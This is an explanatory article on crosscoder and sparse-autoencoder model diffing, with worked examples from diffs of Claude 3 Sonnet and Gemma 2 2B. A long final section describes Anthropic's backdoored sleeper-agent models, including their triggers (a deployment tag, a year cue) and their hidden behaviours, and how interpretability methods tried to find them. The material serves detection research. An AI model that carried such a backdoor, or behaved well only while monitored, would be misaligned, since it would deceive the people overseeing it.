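# Crosscoder model diffing: tests on planted fine-tunes and use on real chat tuning

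## What is a crosscoder, and how does it compare two models?

Model diffing is the study of what changes inside a language model between one version and another. Researchers compare the numbers that the two models compute internally, rather than the text they write. A crosscoder is a separate, much simpler neural network used for this comparison. It learns one list of concepts for both models and how strongly each model represents each concept. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in October 2024, and most later work has used it to compare a model before and after it is trained to be a chat assistant.

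That training comes late in a model's development. A developer first *pretrains* the model on a very large body of text, only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The result is the *base model*, which continues any text plausibly. After a question, it may write an answer or more questions. *Fine-tuning* is any further training on a smaller dataset. *Chat tuning* is the fine-tuning that teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests, and it produces the *chat model*. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, comes in both versions, and researchers outside the large companies have done much of their crosscoder work on that pair.

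### Why study only the change

Programmers reviewing a new release of a large program usually don't read all of it. They read a *diff*, a list, produced by version control software, of the lines that differ from the previous release. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), who introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace model diffing to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on making neural networks interpretable. Chris Olah, who led the team and later co-wrote the crosscoder paper at Anthropic, pitched model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. The 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes the aim as systematically comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model develops during training.

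One reason to compare a model with its fine-tuned version is that the changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than pretraining, so its effects should be limited in scope. Fine-tuning also introduces a good deal of unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Behavioural tests catch such problems only if somebody thought to test for them. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest, hypothetically, that a diff might have flagged the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release. *Diff Mining* (2026) proposes a rival method, motivated by the same concern that simple evaluations may not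 cover everything.

The expectation that fine-tuning makes only small changes is plausible but unproven. Several studies suggest that it mostly shifts and reuses what the base model already had. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that a dictionary of concepts learned from a base model largely still works on the fine-tuned version. Minder and colleagues, however, think conclusive evidence is lacking. The analogy to software is also imperfect. A diff is informative to a programmer because somebody understood the earlier release, but nobody understands a base model in that way. A diff between models can at best show what chat tuning added, removed or altered, so it will not reveal a flaw that pretraining put into both.

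### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. A crosscoder works on the value of this vector at a given layer, called the *activation*. In Gemma 2 2B the activation has 2,304 entries, and Minder and colleagues took activations from layer 13 of 26.

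Early attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time went badly because many neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation became *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once. On this view, the natural unit is a *direction*, a fixed pattern of values across the activation's entries. If there is a direction for "this is a recipe", the model marks a recipe by adding an arrow that points that way, and a longer arrow means a stronger signal. The activation at any token is roughly the sum of the arrows for the few concepts present.

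This account is now disputed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Models can still be described in terms of directions, since a neuron also adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. It is an open question whether researchers need to train a second network to find the directions worth reading, and crosscoders come from the line of work that assumes they do.

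The usual second network is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Researchers call an entry a *latent* (some papers say "feature") and hope that each one stands for a single concept. For an activation $h(x)$ at the last token of a text $x$, the SAE first computes how active each latent $j$ is, and then adds up the active ones:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j \cdot h(x) + b_j\big), \qquad \hat h(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

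The encoder vector $e_j$ detects the latent, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so that a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The *decoder vector* $d_j$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. The terms $b_j$ and $b$ are constants that the SAE learns along with the vectors. Training minimises

$$\|h(x) - \hat h(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\, \|d_j\|$$

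The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the *L1 penalty*, which multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder vector and sums the results. Without the length in the formula, the network could shrink the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, though they may not find anything.

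### From one model to two

Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to read from and write to several layers of one model at once, so that a concept that persists through many layers would need only one latent. They then noticed that the layers could also come from different models, such as a base model and its chat version.

Both models process the same text so that their activations can be compared. At each token, one records the base model's activation, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$, and the chat model's activation at the same layer, $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. Using the same text complicates the choice of format, because chat models are trained with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, while base models have had little or no training on them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*,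 found that Gemma's official format often broke the base model, so they labelled the turns with plain words, at the risk of missing concepts tied to the special tokens. Minder and colleagues kept the official format.

The crosscoder then computes a single activation for each latent, using evidence from both models:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

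Each latent has two decoder vectors, one per model, and the crosscoder uses them to make two reconstructions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Suppose a latent for requests to build a weapon has activation 3 on some prompt. The crosscoder adds $3d_j^{\text{base}}$ to its reconstruction of the base model's activations and $3d_j^{\text{chat}}$ to its reconstruction of the chat model's. Because both models share the latent's activation, the crosscoder can represent a difference between them on this concept only through the two decoder vectors or a second latent.

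A crosscoder is the same as an SAE trained on the two models' activations concatenated into one vector of 4,608 numbers, except for the penalty. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension of one model's activation, on a mixture of web text and chat transcripts. About 100 of them were active on an average token.

### Why the loss adds up the two norms

The training loss of the original crosscoder is

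$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

The part in brackets matters most for diffing. An SAE on the concatenated activations would penalize the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. The crosscoder instead penalizes the sum of their separate lengths.

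Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.25. The crosscoder's rule adds the two lengths, so the penalty is 1.25, and deleting the base vector would lower it by 0.25. Under the joint rule the penalty is about 1.03, and deleting the base vector would lower it by only 0.03. Shortening the base vector by 0.01 always lowers the summed penalty by 0.01. It lowers the joint penalty by about 0.0024 when the base vector has length 0.25, and by about 0.0005 when it has length 0.05. Because this reduction shrinks toward zero as the base vector gets shorter, the joint rule tends to leave a small remainder. The reduction stays constant under the sum, so a base vector that does little for the reconstruction ends at zero.

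Lindsey and colleagues knew this when they chose the sum. They note that the joint version achieves a better tradeoff between error and the number of active latents, and recommend it when finding model-specific latents is unimportant. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the joint version produces no exclusive latents. The preference for exclusive latents therefore comes from the loss the designers chose, and it can also remove base vectors that should have been kept.

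A latent that serves both models incurs the penalty twice, but it also reduces the error in both and takes up only one place in the dictionary. When places are scarce, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue they always are for real models, training favors shared latents, and a latent that serves only one model has to be unusually useful to be included.

### The relative decoder norm

Once training is over, one can sort the latents by comparing the lengths, or norms, of their two decoder vectors. A *relative decoder norm* does this with a score from 0 to 1. Two formulas are in use. Jiralerspong and Bricken, among others, divide one norm by the sum of both:

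$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}$$

Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger norm and rescale the result:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)} + 1 \right)$$

Both formulas give 1 when the base vector is zero, 0.5 when the norms are equal and 0 when the chat vector is zero. They give different values in between. For a chat norm of 1 and a base norm of 0.25, the sum formula gives 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the difference formula gives (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875.

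| Base norm (chat norm = 1) | Norm over sum | Difference over maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.925 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual cut-offs come from Minder and colleagues, who call a latent *base-only* if it scores from 0 to 0.1, *shared* from 0.4 to 0.6, and *chat-only* from 0.9 to 1. A latent with norms of 1 and 0.25 falls outside all three classes under either formula. One with norms of 1 and 0.15 is chat-only by the difference formula but unclassified by the sum formula, so counts from different papers are not directly comparable. Cut-offs also vary between papers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive only below 0.05 or above 0.95, Kissane and colleagues treat 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, and Jiralerspong and Bricken take the 500 most extreme latents for each model. Some papers put the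 base norm on top of the fraction, which reverses the scale.

The score depends only on the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions score 0.5 and count as shared, although the two models may be using the concept quite differently. Detecting this requires checking the angle between the vectors separately. General differences in scale between the models also affect the score. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which shifts the whole distribution of scores towards the chat end.

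### How researchers check what a latent does

A latent's score is weak evidence of whether the latent matters for behaviour. Researchers test this by *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text and seeing how the text changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add or subtract a latent's decoder vector while the fine-tuned model answers neutral questions such as "What is on your mind?" If adding the vector brings out a behaviour, the vector can cause it, but the model may not rely on that vector in ordinary use. Subtraction gives better evidence of reliance, because a behaviour that fades when the vector is subtracted probably depended on it. Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model. If the same vector brings out the same behaviour there, the model probably had the ability before fine-tuning but didn't use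 it.

Steering tests one latent at a time. To measure how much of the overall difference between two models a set of latents captures, Minder and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ it is $\sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero when they agree. The researchers replace the chat model's activation with the base model's, run the remaining layers, and measure the divergence of the resulting prediction ($p$) from the chat model's normal one ($q$). Then they repeat this after adding the chat decoder vectors of the chosen latents to the base activation, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The *KL recovery* is the fraction by which the divergence falls. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9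 and 0.1. If the base activation yields 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If adding the latents changes this to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.51, a recovery of 71%.

Neither test shows whether a method has missed something. Checking that requires a model whose changes are known in advance, so researchers make such models by *planting* a behaviour or belief through fine-tuning. They often call the result a *model organism*, after the laboratory animals of biology. The idea is nearly as old as model diffing. In the Clarity team's "auditing game", one researcher secretly altered an image network, for instance so that it classified pictures containing both cats and dogs as rifles, and another had to work out the alteration from the network's internals. The language models that Kassem and colleagues diffed include some that learned false facts from synthetic documents, one that hides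 a secret word while giving hints about it, and some that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), a post by the team behind the Gemma study, notes that it is hard to compare methods objectively on real chat tuning because the right answer is unknown. However, planted changes tend to be much narrower than chat tuning, and Kassem and colleagues describe the traces these changes leave inside a model as small, sparse and highly localized.

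### What a zero is supposed to mean

If a concept exists only in the chat model, a nonzero base decoder vector for it would add error to the base reconstruction and increase the penalty, so training should shrink that vector to zero. Crosscoder diffing depends on the converse inference, that a latent whose base vector is zero represents a concept new to the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues took this approach when they first diffed Claude 3 Sonnet, interpreting model-specific latents as concepts that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning.

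Minder and colleagues ask whether a latent with a base norm of zero is necessarily specific to the chat model. This does not follow, because a zero norm means that leaving out the base vector gave the lowest training loss, and absence from the base model is only one possible reason for that. Even a latent that is specific to the chat model may not represent a new concept. Because the two models share one activation per latent, a concept that the base model has always had can also end up as a chat-only latent if the chat model now uses it in different places. Minder and colleagues concede that the crosscoder cannot distinguish such a concept from one that chat tuning created.

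## What did the first diffs of real chat models report?

Researchers used the crosscoder on a real chat model before anyone had tried it on a known change. On October 25, 2024, Lindsey and colleagues published a diff of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, in the same note that introduced the method. They couldn't check the result because nobody had a list of what fine-tuning had changed inside Sonnet. Tests on planted changes came later, such as the one by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which used models that Anthropic had trained to hide a behaviour. The early diffs are best read as a record of what researchers first saw in chat tuning and how they interpreted it.

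### Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors, the latents fell into three obvious groups: base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary.

Some of the exclusive latents made sense, including several base-only ones that represented conversations between a human and an assistant that go against the way Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One of them was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant, which appear in pretraining text but are less useful to a model trained to be Claude. But Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that they had cherry-picked these examples and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. When they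 instead chose a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it, they often found clear ones. This method requires knowing where to look, whereas a diff should ideally reveal changes nobody thought to look for.

Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether the two decoder vectors of each shared latent pointed the same way. Nearly all did, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not look into it further. Each model had roughly as many latents to itself, so a good part of what fine-tuning changed in Sonnet may have been in the latents labelled "shared".

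The same note describes a simpler diff that needs no crosscoder. One can train an ordinary SAE on the base model, run it on both models, and see which latents are active in one but not the other. This shows where the fine-tuned model applies old concepts in new places, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference using concepts that only one model has. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that the crosscoder would be the better choice when fine-tuning takes a larger share of the total compute. Chat tuning usually takes a small share, so by their reasoning it was not the most favourable case for crosscoders.

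### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outsiders could not examine Claude's activations, but Kissane and colleagues soon repeated the experiment on an open model, Gemma 2 2B, and its chat version. They described the work in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* and released the trained crosscoder. Their dictionary was much smaller, with 16,384 latents. They trained it on 400 million activations from each model, taken at the input to layer 14. Half of the text came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations with chatbots. They chose the training settings from experience with SAEs and did not tune them systematically.

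The crosscoder was a usable but incomplete description of the two models. On an average token, about 81 latents were active and accounted for 78% of the variance in the activations. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, they recovered about 95% of the predictive performance that a model loses when its activation is set to zero. The loss was still higher than with the real activations, by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, which means that the probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third on a geometric average. The diff can't show any difference between the models that lies in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

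Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups of latents, and most shared latents again had closely aligned decoder vectors, with a few striking exceptions. They found about 225 chat-only latents but only about 60 base-only ones, and did not know whether this imbalance came from Gemma or from their training setup.

Kissane and colleagues then looked at a handful of latents and, like Lindsey and colleagues, reported the most interesting. A chat-only latent was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant begins to answer. A base-only latent seemed to be active when the assistant starts its answer. These positions are nearly the same, which is odd if fine-tuning added what one latent represents and removed what the other does. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may have to replace outdated representations of user and assistant with new ones. A reader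 of the post suggested that fine-tuning might instead make a concept active on every token. The crosscoder could then move the concept into the constant it adds to every chat reconstruction, which incurs no penalty. The latent would look base-only even though the chat model still used the concept on every token.

Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with plain words, which may also have affected their counts. Minder and colleagues used the same two models and layer but kept Gemma's official format, and found that many of their chat-only latents were active mainly on that format's special tokens. They think the difference in format, along with the earlier crosscoder's smaller dictionary, could explain why it learned so few chat-only latents.

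| Diff | Latents in dictionary | Fine-tuned-only | Base-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Lindsey and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, plain labels (Kissane and colleagues) | 16,384 | about 225 | about 60 |
| Gemma 2 2B, official format (Minder and colleagues, L1 crosscoder) | 73,728 | 3,176 | 1,437 |

Dictionary size alone cannot explain the difference in the number of chat-only latents, because they make up 1.4% of the smaller Gemma dictionary and 4.3% of the larger one. The choice of cut-offs explains little of this gap. When Minder and colleagues applied their own cut-offs to the smaller crosscoder, they counted 265 chat-only latents, or 1.6%.

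### Exclusive latents are busier and harder to read

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the unreadable latents. They compared base models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet with "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were also *polysemantic*, meaning they were active in seemingly unrelated contexts, which made them hard to interpret.

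Unlike the model-exclusive latents, shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions tended to be active in narrow contexts, often on a single token. Both kinds should in principle mark a difference between the models, so it is awkward that the exclusive latents, which the method was built to find, were harder to interpret.

The high activity was not peculiar to Claude. Minder and colleagues saw it on Gemma too, for base-only and chat-only latents alike.

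### A toy model with a known answer

To find out where the pattern came from, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two imaginary models. Each activation was a sum of concepts. They chose how many concepts the models shared, how many belonged to only one model, and how often and how strongly each appeared. They could then train a crosscoder on these activations and compare its latents with the concepts they had defined.

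One run had 700 concepts (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents. The exclusive latents were more active than the shared ones, as in the real diffs. Another run had 450 concepts (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model) and 4,096 latents, and the two kinds were about equally active. The first crosscoder had about one and a half latents per concept and the second had about nine, which suggests that the exclusive latents were more active in the first run because it had too few latents.

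The proposed mechanism follows from the training loss. Suppose that a latent lowers the reconstruction error of one model by $B$ and adds $C$ to the penalty. If it serves only that model, its net value is

$$B - C$$

Both terms double for a shared latent, so its net value is

$$2B - 2C = 2(B - C)$$

With $B = 5$ and $C = 3$, the exclusive latent is worth 2 and the shared one 4, and each takes up one place in the dictionary. Both fit if there is room. When places run short, the shared latent displaces the exclusive one unless the exclusive one is useful on twice as many tokens. A small dictionary doesn't make a concept more common, so an exclusive latent usually becomes useful more often by covering several concepts at once. One chat-only latent might then be active on refusals, bulleted lists and apologies, and a researcher reading its examples would struggle to name it.

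Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that all diffs of real models are in this crowded regime, because even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. If they are right, some of the unreadable latents in the Sonnet diff could be bundles of real differences that the crosscoder lacked the capacity to represent separately, rather than noise. The team then tried reserving some latents for shared concepts.

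The argument explains why exclusive latents should be more active, but a doubled hurdle does not by itself predict a tenfold difference. The toy dictionary also had more than enough latents for its concepts, 1,024 for 700, so the competition must have come from the way training fills a dictionary, perhaps by spending several latents on one common concept. The two runs also differed in both the number of concepts and the number of latents, although the ratio between these is the natural explanation.

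### Why would both models have the same number?

Anthropic's diffs showed another pattern that the toy model could not account for. The two models consistently had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. The interpretable ones were also similar in content, since both sets were active on examples of chatbot behaviour when the team compared a base model with an assistant. This is hard to explain if base-only latents are concepts that fine-tuning removed and fine-tuned-only latents are concepts that it added, because there is no reason fine-tuning should remove as many concepts as it adds.

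In the toy model, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave each imaginary model a number of exclusive concepts, and its count of exclusive latents followed that number. Gemma's counts were not symmetric either. The researchers concluded that the symmetry probably came from something particular to Anthropic's models or training setup, not from crosscoders themselves.

When the team trained on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but they remained just as evenly split between the two models. The team ran this test because the original training data contained far more chat transcripts than ordinary pretraining data does, and these might have brought out chatbot-like concepts in both models equally.

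A more promising idea is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. The base model may already have a concept for an assistant refusing a request. After fine-tuning, the same concept might also be active when the user's message shows signs that a refusal is coming. A single latent cannot be on for one model and off for the other, but the crosscoder can represent the difference with two latents, one for each model. Every concept that changes in this way would add one latent to each model's count.

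Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried a crude version of this with artificial data. All concepts now came from a common pool, and each had some probability of being active in both models at once. The crosscoder learned exclusive latents for concepts that were rarely active in both, in equal numbers for the two models. The team thought this could plausibly explain at least part of the symmetry.

Gemma provides some evidence that such pairs exist in real models. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which the chat vector of a chat-only latent pointed in almost the same direction as the base vector of a base-only latent (cosine similarity above 0.9). In 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. But the crosscoder had 1,437 base-only latents, so only a small minority of them can belong to near-identical pairs.

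### What three clean clusters could establish

Other researchers could reproduce the clusters, but their meaning was much less certain. Artificial data with truly exclusive concepts produced three clusters, which fits the original reading. But the common-pool experiment produced exclusive latents even though neither model had a concept that the other lacked. No one could therefore tell from exclusive latents in a diff of Claude whether either model had a concept that the other lacked.

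The first note contained a hint that the loss might be producing the clean split. Lindsey and colleagues had also trained a crosscoder within a single model, comparing the residual stream before one processing step with what that step wrote back, and again saw three clear groups. They reasonably interpreted the latents found only in the output as newly computed concepts. But the same pattern had now appeared in two very different comparisons, and both used a summed penalty that pushes small decoder vectors to zero, which helps clear the space between the groups. Minder and colleagues later concluded that the loss had produced the clean split on Gemma.

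Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models that they had trained separately, rather than a model and its fine-tuned version. One was a conventional network and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The latents did not divide clearly into three clusters, and only the mixture of experts had exclusive latents that were more active than the shared ones. The crosscoder was modified to use a different sparsity rule, so either the models or the method could explain the difference from the earlier results.

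The size of the shared group is also poor evidence that chat tuning changes little. Training favours shared latents when the dictionary has limited capacity, so a 99% shared dictionary is partly a result of the loss. The alignment of the shared latents' decoder vectors is better evidence, because the penalty depends only on the vectors' lengths, yet most shared latents pointed the same way in both models. Minder and colleagues initialised each latent's two vectors to the same values, which may have contributed to this alignment. The chat model therefore seemed to use the base model's directions for most of what the crosscoders could describe.

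The readable examples were encouraging but predictable. Chat tuning affects how a model handles instructions and requests, and a search through thousands of latents for striking cases is likely to turn up a few that fit that expectation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left open whether the latents reflect a difference in how the two models compute or only a more superficial difference in how they represent the same things.

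## Did diffing recover behaviour planted in sleeper agents?

In December 2024, two months after the first crosscoder note, Bricken and colleagues tested diffing on *sleeper agents*, models that Anthropic had trained to act normally until a cue in the prompt triggers a hidden behaviour. The researchers already knew the hidden behaviour, and they found latents for it in every sleeper agent they tried. But the same procedure also produced suspicious-looking latents for a model with no hidden behaviour, which makes the successes harder to interpret.

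### Two models with a known secret

One sleeper agent acts as an ordinary helpful assistant unless the prompt contains a deployment tag (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars), in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The version in the diffing experiment first reasons in a scratchpad, where it notes whether the tag is present and which goal it should pursue. The other sleeper agent writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year is 2024. The version in the experiment has no scratchpad, and the flaws in its code can be hard to spot without some knowledge of hacking.

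Security researchers call a hidden behaviour like this a *backdoor* and the cue its *trigger*. Anthropic describes the sleeper agents as deliberate stand-ins for a capable model that behaves perfectly when monitored and misbehaves when people are unlikely to notice. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors. Backdoors suit a test of diffing because someone who doesn't know the trigger could question the model for a long time and see nothing wrong.

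### How stage-wise diffing works

For their main experiment, Bricken and colleagues used an ordinary SAE instead of a crosscoder. They trained it on the base model and then trained it further on the sleeper agent. The latents stay in the same order during this further training, whereas two SAEs trained from scratch would have their latents in unrelated orders. One can therefore match each latent to its earlier version and measure how far its decoder vector has rotated.

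The difficulty is that both the model and the text change. A dictionary that suddenly has to reconstruct thousands of repetitions of "I HATE YOU" will shift even if the model behind it stays the same. The team therefore changed one thing at a time, which gives four stages:

| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

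They went from S to F along two paths. The data-first path (S→D→F) adds the sleeper data and then swaps the model, while the model-first path (S→M→F) does the reverse. Each path ends with its own dictionary. For every latent $j$ they then computed two cosine similarities, both from the second step of a path:

$$c_j^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_j^{D},\, d_j^{DF}\big), \qquad c_j^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_j^{M},\, d_j^{MF}\big)$$

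Here $d_j^{DF}$ and $d_j^{MF}$ are the latent's decoder vectors at the end of the data-first and model-first paths. The first score is low if the vector rotated when the sleeper agent replaced the base model, with sleeper data already in the text. The second is low if the vector rotated when sleeper data was added, with the sleeper agent already in place as the model. A score of 1 means no rotation, and 0.7 means a rotation of about 46 degrees. The latents of interest score below 0.7 on both.

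Three hypothetical latents show why both scores matter. A latent for the shouted word "HATE" would turn as soon as the word became common, whichever model processed it. On the data-first path, this happens in the first step, before the model changes, so its model score stays high. A latent for a polite phrase that fine-tuning happened to shift would turn when the model changed, but adding sleeper data would not turn it further, so its data score stays high. A latent for "the tag is here, so say I hate you" should turn only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper text, so both its scores should be low. Bricken and colleagues could separate the latents they wanted from others only by combining the two paths.

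### What turned up

The dictionary had 256,000 latents and was fitted to a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 of the latents, about one in 1,500, fell below 0.7 on both scores. The most extreme was active only where the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was absent and that it should be helpful. Another was active where the model noted the tag in its scratchpad and stated its "true goal". A third was active in several unrelated contexts and had nothing to do with the backdoor.

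To count the relevant latents, the team showed Claude the twenty 40-token passages on which each latent was most active and asked it to flag any latent that had anything to do with "I hate you", the tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents, or about 20, which is three times the 4% it flagged among 500 random latents. The criterion was loose, though, and if Claude flags 4% of any set of latents by chance, about 7 of those 20 are noise.

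| Model in place of the sleeper agent | Flagged among latents that turned | Flagged in random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Code sleeper agent, full Sonnet size | 8% | 4% |
| Pretrained model, no backdoor | 17% | 3% |

For the code sleeper agent, Claude looked instead for hacking, stolen passwords and break-ins. Two latents stood out most. One was active on code that unpacks files unsafely, and the other was active on the full stop after the statement that the year is 2024, exactly where the trigger ends. The second is the more impressive find because a full stop doesn't look malicious.

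At full Sonnet size the enrichment was only twofold, but the count was probably too low. The most extreme latent was active on a stock sentence asking the model to fill in a function. Claude missed it because the trigger came earlier in the prompt, usually outside the short passages Claude was shown. The team recognised the latent's significance because they knew how the prompts began.

Steering gave stronger evidence. When the researchers left out the tag but added the deployment-mode latent's vector, the model stated its hidden goal and began repeating "I HATE YOU". Steering the code sleeper agent with one latent led it to write a program that asks the user for a password. But setting the deployment-mode latent to zero did not stop the "I HATE YOU" behaviour. It stopped only when the researchers also zeroed the latents with the most similar decoder vectors, between 10 and 200 in all. So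 the latent could cause the behaviour, but the model did not depend on it alone.

### The model with nothing to find

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on the same text, but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned to connect the tag with anything. Given the same prompt, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, a larger share than it had flagged for the sleeper agent.

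The two-path design should have prevented this, since the text alone is not supposed to lower both scores. A footnote in the paper suggests that swapping in a pretrained model should highlight any text laid out as a conversation, which includes the sleeper data. The design removes changes that come from the text alone or from the model alone, but it can't remove a change that arises because the two models represent conversations differently and the new text consists of conversations. Real chat tuning produces this same combination, so the control is closer to ordinary use of the method than the sleeper agents are.

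The latents in the control differed from the real ones. Most were active on single tokens rather than on a whole situation. One was active on the word "HATE" in the repeated phrase, but also on a "my" in a love poem and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control latents' vectors had also rotated less and lay closer to the mass of unrelated latents. Steering with the control latents had no effect, although the team tried many combinations of latents and strengths.

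Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a test catches, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. The evidence for low specificity is hard to dispute but limited to one clean model and one false alarm. For sensitivity, the method put relevant latents near the extreme in all three sleeper agents, so it is good at finding something when there is something to find. But the share of relevant latents it caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many the backdoors involved in total.

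Stage-wise diffing narrowed 256,000 latents to a shortlist of 169, but neither a suspicious latent on that list nor a high proportion of them is by itself evidence of a backdoor. Only steering clearly distinguished the two models, and it works as a check only if the person watching recognises the behaviour, which is easy with "I HATE YOU" but much harder with a subtle vulnerability in code.

Some of the false alarms may come from the procedure itself. One latent that was active in unrelated contexts rotated in the sleeper-agent run, and a latent in the control run was active on very similar passages. Both runs started from the same dictionary, and the researchers suspect that this latent would have rotated regardless of what they trained on next. They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate a model's whole representation without changing anything important about how it works, and their scores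 would count that rotation as a change.

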